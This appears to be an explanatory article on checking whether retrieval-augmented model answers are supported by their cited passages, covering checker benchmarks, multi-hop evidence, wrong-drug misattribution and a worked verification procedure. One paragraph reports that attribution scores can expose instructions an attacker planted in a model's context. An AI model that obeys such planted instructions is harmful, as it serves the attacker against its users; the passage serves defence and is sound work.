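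If a sentence states that the director of *Harbour Light* was born in Norway and cites P1, P2 and P3, then P1 and P2 pass and P3 fails, because the remaining passages stop entailing the sentence only when P1 or P2 is removed. This is a leave-one-out test of support, but it differs from leave-one-out on the model in how it treats passages that are each sufficient. If a sentence about Berg's birthplace cites both P2 and P4, both pass, because each is enough by itself.

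Many checkers are now general language models with a prompt. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), Do Rosario and Atef told GPT-6 Astra to accept a claim only if the evidence states or directly entails every important part of it. They told it to reject a claim for any missing detail, wrong number or date, wrong person or thing, or overly broad statement, and not to use outside knowledge. GPT-6 Astra was about as accurate as Jev, a model built to answer closed questions with probabilities, but the two made different errors.

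### How often checkers are wrong

The main public benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 human-labeled test claims from 11 datasets. It ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

In November 2026, the best checkers scored just under 80%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, reported 79.51% for a system their company sells. The best score on the leaderboard was 79.45%, for nimble-v4-max, and the difference is far too small to matter.

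GauntletScore splits a claim into parts and sends them to two fast commercial models. It also uses a third, general-purpose model unless the first two both give high confidence that the evidence supports the claim. It counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. The table compares it with one of the fast models used alone.

| Claims | Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
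|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 datasets | GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| | One fast model | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | GauntletScore | 95.0% | 57.9% | 76.5% |
| | One fast model | 97.4% | 36.8% | 67.1% |

The news summaries included only 57 unsupported claims. GauntletScore caught 33 of them and the fast model caught 21. Eight of the 15 claims that only GauntletScore got right depended on reading a summary one sentence at a time, so it makes sense to check single facts here too. But most of GauntletScore's advantage may come from its third model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, that model alone scored 79.6% and the whole system scored 80.0%, which is not a statistically significant difference.

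The practical meaning of these rates depends on how many claims lack support. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise documents. The rates for the latest models of four leading developers ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. If 10 of 100 claims lacked support, GauntletScore at its average rates would flag about 24 claims, of which 8 would lack support and 16 would be false alarms. It would accept the other 76, including about 2 without support.

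The average also hides large differences between subjects. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, the leading published systems scored only 59.0% to 60.6%. According to *ThinknCheck* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter checker MiniCheck scored 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it scored 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. A checker needs to be tested on labelled claims from the kind of text it will check.

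*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes such a trial, in which experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found 5 errors. The sample included extra claims that a second checker had disputed, and correcting for this gives an error rate of 3.2% among all accepted claims (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The errors were small but clinically relevant. One answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another presented a weaker recommendation as the strongest kind.

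Experts found errors in 27.3% of the claims on which the checkers disagreed and 2.2% of the others, although the first figure probably represents only 3 errors in 11 claims. Similarly, when both fast models in Hobbs and Hinson's much larger test were confident that the evidence supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, on 5,911 claims. Disagreement with a second checker can therefore show which claims a person should read first.

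### Evidence that has to be combined

Checkers have more difficulty when the support for a claim is spread across several passages. *InteGround* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) turned multi-hop questions and their answers into statements that needed at least three pieces of evidence. It also used EntailmentBank, a set of school-science statements with the facts that prove them. It gave each checker either all the necessary evidence or only part of it. A perfect checker would accept every statement when given all the evidence and none when given only part.

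| Checker | HotpotQA: all evidence | Part | MuSiQue: all evidence | Part | EntailmentBank: all evidence | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned entailment model (NLI-xlarge) | 82% | 10% | 48% | 5% | 87% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88% | 31% | 59% | 15% | 97% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 25% | 48% | 16% | 97% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 5% | 31% | 2% | 85% | 32% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge. The HotpotQA results show this most clearly, because the missing facts are specific ones about people, films and places. The EntailmentBank results are less worrying than they look. For example, one statement depends on the fact that a hemisphere of the Earth is a kind of place, but a sensible reader would accept the statement without being told this.

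The low acceptance rates on MuSiQue may partly reflect faulty labels. For example, one statement is that Honda, Toyota and Nissan opened US assembly plants in 1981. Its evidence is labelled complete but gives 1981 only as the year of some export restraints, so a strict checker would be right to reject the statement. The models in this test also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may combine evidence better.

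Testing passages one at a time makes the problem worse. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) found that fine-tuned entailment models were worse than a simple similarity measure at ranking evidence spread over several sentences, probably because a sentence with only part of the proof looks neutral by itself. For example, P1 doesn't mention Norway. The checker should therefore receive all the influential passages at once.

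### Real evidence about the wrong drug

A claim can also match a passage that is about a different subject. For example, a model asked about one drug may report another drug's trial results as if they were for the first, and cite the paper they came from. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) found in *Deceptive Grounding* that such answers can pass automatic checks of grounding and citations, because every statement comes from a real document.

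In tests designed to provoke this error, 13 models made it at rates from 8% to 87%. Models with medical fine-tuning still made it at rates of up to 86.7%. In a deployed system, the error affected 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs. The rate was 13.6% for pairs with recently approved drugs, which probably have less evidence of their own to retrieve.

Of the four combinations, this is a misreading. Caruzzo and colleagues confirmed the influence by removing the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents. The models then stopped attaching that evidence to the wrong drug but made up claims instead, so deleting a misread passage does not guarantee a correct answer.

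An entailment check misses that the evidence is about the wrong drug if the claim doesn't name the drug. For example, "It reduced deaths by a fifth" follows from a passage about any drug that did so. The remedy is to add the drug's name from the question to the claim before checking it, and to keep the passage's title, which may name the other drug. A check that the evidence concerns the right drug had a precision of 97.0% and found 98.7% of the errors.

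Checking only that citations exist would catch few of the bad ones. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), about 0.7% of 4,863 citations in answers to biomedical research questions did not exist, but a language model judged that 15.9% of the real ones did not support their claims.

### Checking answers against their top sources

Attribution can also reduce the amount of text that a checker has to read. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 answers by Llama-3-8B from each of HotpotQA and Natural Questions:

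1. Select the top k sentences with ContextCite, as in the pruning experiment (with their whole paragraphs for HotpotQA).
2. Ask Llama-3-8B to merge the question and its answer into one statement.
3. Give it the selected text and ask whether it can conclude that the statement is correct.
4. Use the probability of "yes" as the verification score.

For comparison, they repeated the check with the full context. They used AUC to measure how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the change in AUC compared with the full context.

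| Sentences selected (k) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0% | – |
| 2 | +3.3% | – |
| 4 | +1.4% | +2.5% |
| 8 | +1.5% | +4.8% |
| 16 | +1.2% | +3.3% |
| 32 | – | +1.4% |
| 64 | – | +1.2% |
| 128 | – | −0.4% |

A short selection helped most, but the check remained weak, with a best AUC of about 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.74 on Natural Questions. One reason may be that the model was checking its own answers, so it could misread a passage the same way twice. A separate checker would avoid this.

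The HotpotQA result for k = 1 is surprising because most of those questions need two paragraphs and the model was given only one, so it must often have judged the answer from incomplete evidence. The gain may therefore come more from removing distractors than from finding the right evidence. The experiment compared ContextCite's selection only with the full context. Comparing it with a selection based on similarity would show whether the check depends on choosing passages that influenced the answer.

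The same scores can reveal instructions that an attacker has planted in the context. The planted text ranked first in 90% of handcrafted attacks and 85% of computer-optimised attacks on Phi-3-mini, and in 98.8% of computer-optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B.

### A procedure for checking a claim

The following procedure combines the two tests:

1. Split the answer into single facts. Keep the original words for scoring, and write a stand-alone version of each fact, with names in place of pronouns, for the checker.
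2. Remove each passage in turn. Count it as influential if the claim becomes at most half as likely, which is a fall of at least 0.69 in log-probability.
3. Ask the checker whether the influential passages, taken together, support the stand-alone version. If they don't, or if there are none, ask again with the whole context.
4. If the context supports the claim but no passage is influential, find the passages that state the same fact and remove them together.
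5. If the claim is still about as likely, or if the context does not support it and no passage is influential, run the model without any context.
6. If a passage is influential but the context does not support the claim, have a person compare the two.

The threshold in step 2 is only a starting point, and it works better for single facts than for long sentences.

Suppose a user asks for a short description of *Harbour Light*, and the context contains P1 to P4 in their original wording. P1 names Anna Berg as the director, P2 and P4 each give Norway as her birthplace, and P3 gives Iceland as the filming location. The model writes four sentences. Its earlier sentences stay fixed while the passages are removed. All the probabilities below are invented.

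| Claim | Probability with all passages | Lowest probability after removing one passage | Fall in log-probability | Does the context support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Anna Berg directed *Harbour Light*. | 0.80 | 0.02 (without P1) | 3.69 | Yes, P1 |
| B. She was born in Norway. | 0.60 | 0.57 (without P2) | 0.05 | Yes, P2 or P4 |
| C. The film is set in Iceland. | 0.40 | 0.02 (without P3) | 3.00 | No |
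| D. The dialogue is in Norwegian. | 0.20 | 0.19 (without P2) | 0.05 | No |

Claim A passes both tests with the same passage. It is grounded, and the reader needs to see only P1.

Claim B has support but no influential passage, so step 4 removes P2 and P4 together. The claim's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.02, a drop of 3.40 in natural log-probability. The claim is therefore grounded, and the first test missed this because each passage made up for the loss of the other. If the probability had stayed at 0.57, step 5 would have removed the whole context. If it still hardly changed, that would suggest the model had relied on prior knowledge, and the passages would be correct but post-rationalised citations.

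Claim C depends on P3 but goes beyond it, since a film shot in one country can be set in another. A lenient checker might accept this claim, while a strict one might reject a fair paraphrase of some other passage. At the error rates above, many rejections are false alarms. The removal test lets a person settle these quickly, because they have to read only the passage the claim depends on, which here is P3.

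No passage supports claim D, and the passages had almost no direct effect on it. Removing all the context lowers its probability only from 0.20 to 0.18, a fall of 0.11 in log-probability. But this test kept the model's earlier sentence saying that Berg was born in Norway. Suppose that removing that sentence along with the context lowers the probability to 0.01, a fall of 3.00 in log-probability. Then the model probably guessed the language from the director's birthplace, and claim D is an unsupported addition even though the guess started from a grounded claim.

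If there had been a large fall with all the context removed, several passages might have influenced claim D together. The next step would then be to remove those passages in groups and show them to the checker again.

The result also helps decide what to do next. Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, note that an answer can depart from the passages because the search failed or the model made an error in writing. A system that can predict when this will happen can use a fallback. For claim D, no passage gives the language, so a new search might help. For claim C, the system could ask the model to correct the sentence using P3, or delete it. Claims A and B can stay as they are.

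### Grounded and true

A grounded claim can still be false, because the passage behind it may be wrong. If Anna Berg was born in Sweden, P2 and P4 are both wrong, but claim B still passes every test in the procedure. Claim D may be true even though nothing in the context supports it. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo et al., 2026) found that models accept medical evidence at face value even when it has been altered to conflict with the facts, so an answer can follow its sources closely and still give dangerous advice.

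Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that many detectors label a true statement a hallucination just because the retrieved text does not support it. Their method estimates the chance that a claim is true in different ways, depending on whether the retrieved text supports it. The laws of probability give a simple way to combine two such estimates:

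P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(not supported) × P(true | not supported)

Suppose a checker gives a claim an 80% chance of being supported by the passages. If 95% of supported claims and 60% of unsupported ones are true, the claim has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88 of being true. The 95% depends on how reliable the passages are, and the 60% on how much the model knows about the subject. Fadeeva and colleagues' method found factual errors more accurately than existing detectors.

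Together, a removal test and an entailment check show which passages a claim rests on, but neither can show that those passages are true. To find out whether P2 and P4 are true, someone checking claim B would have to compare them with an outside source. They should also check whether one was copied from the other, because a copied error makes two passages agree without making either more reliable.
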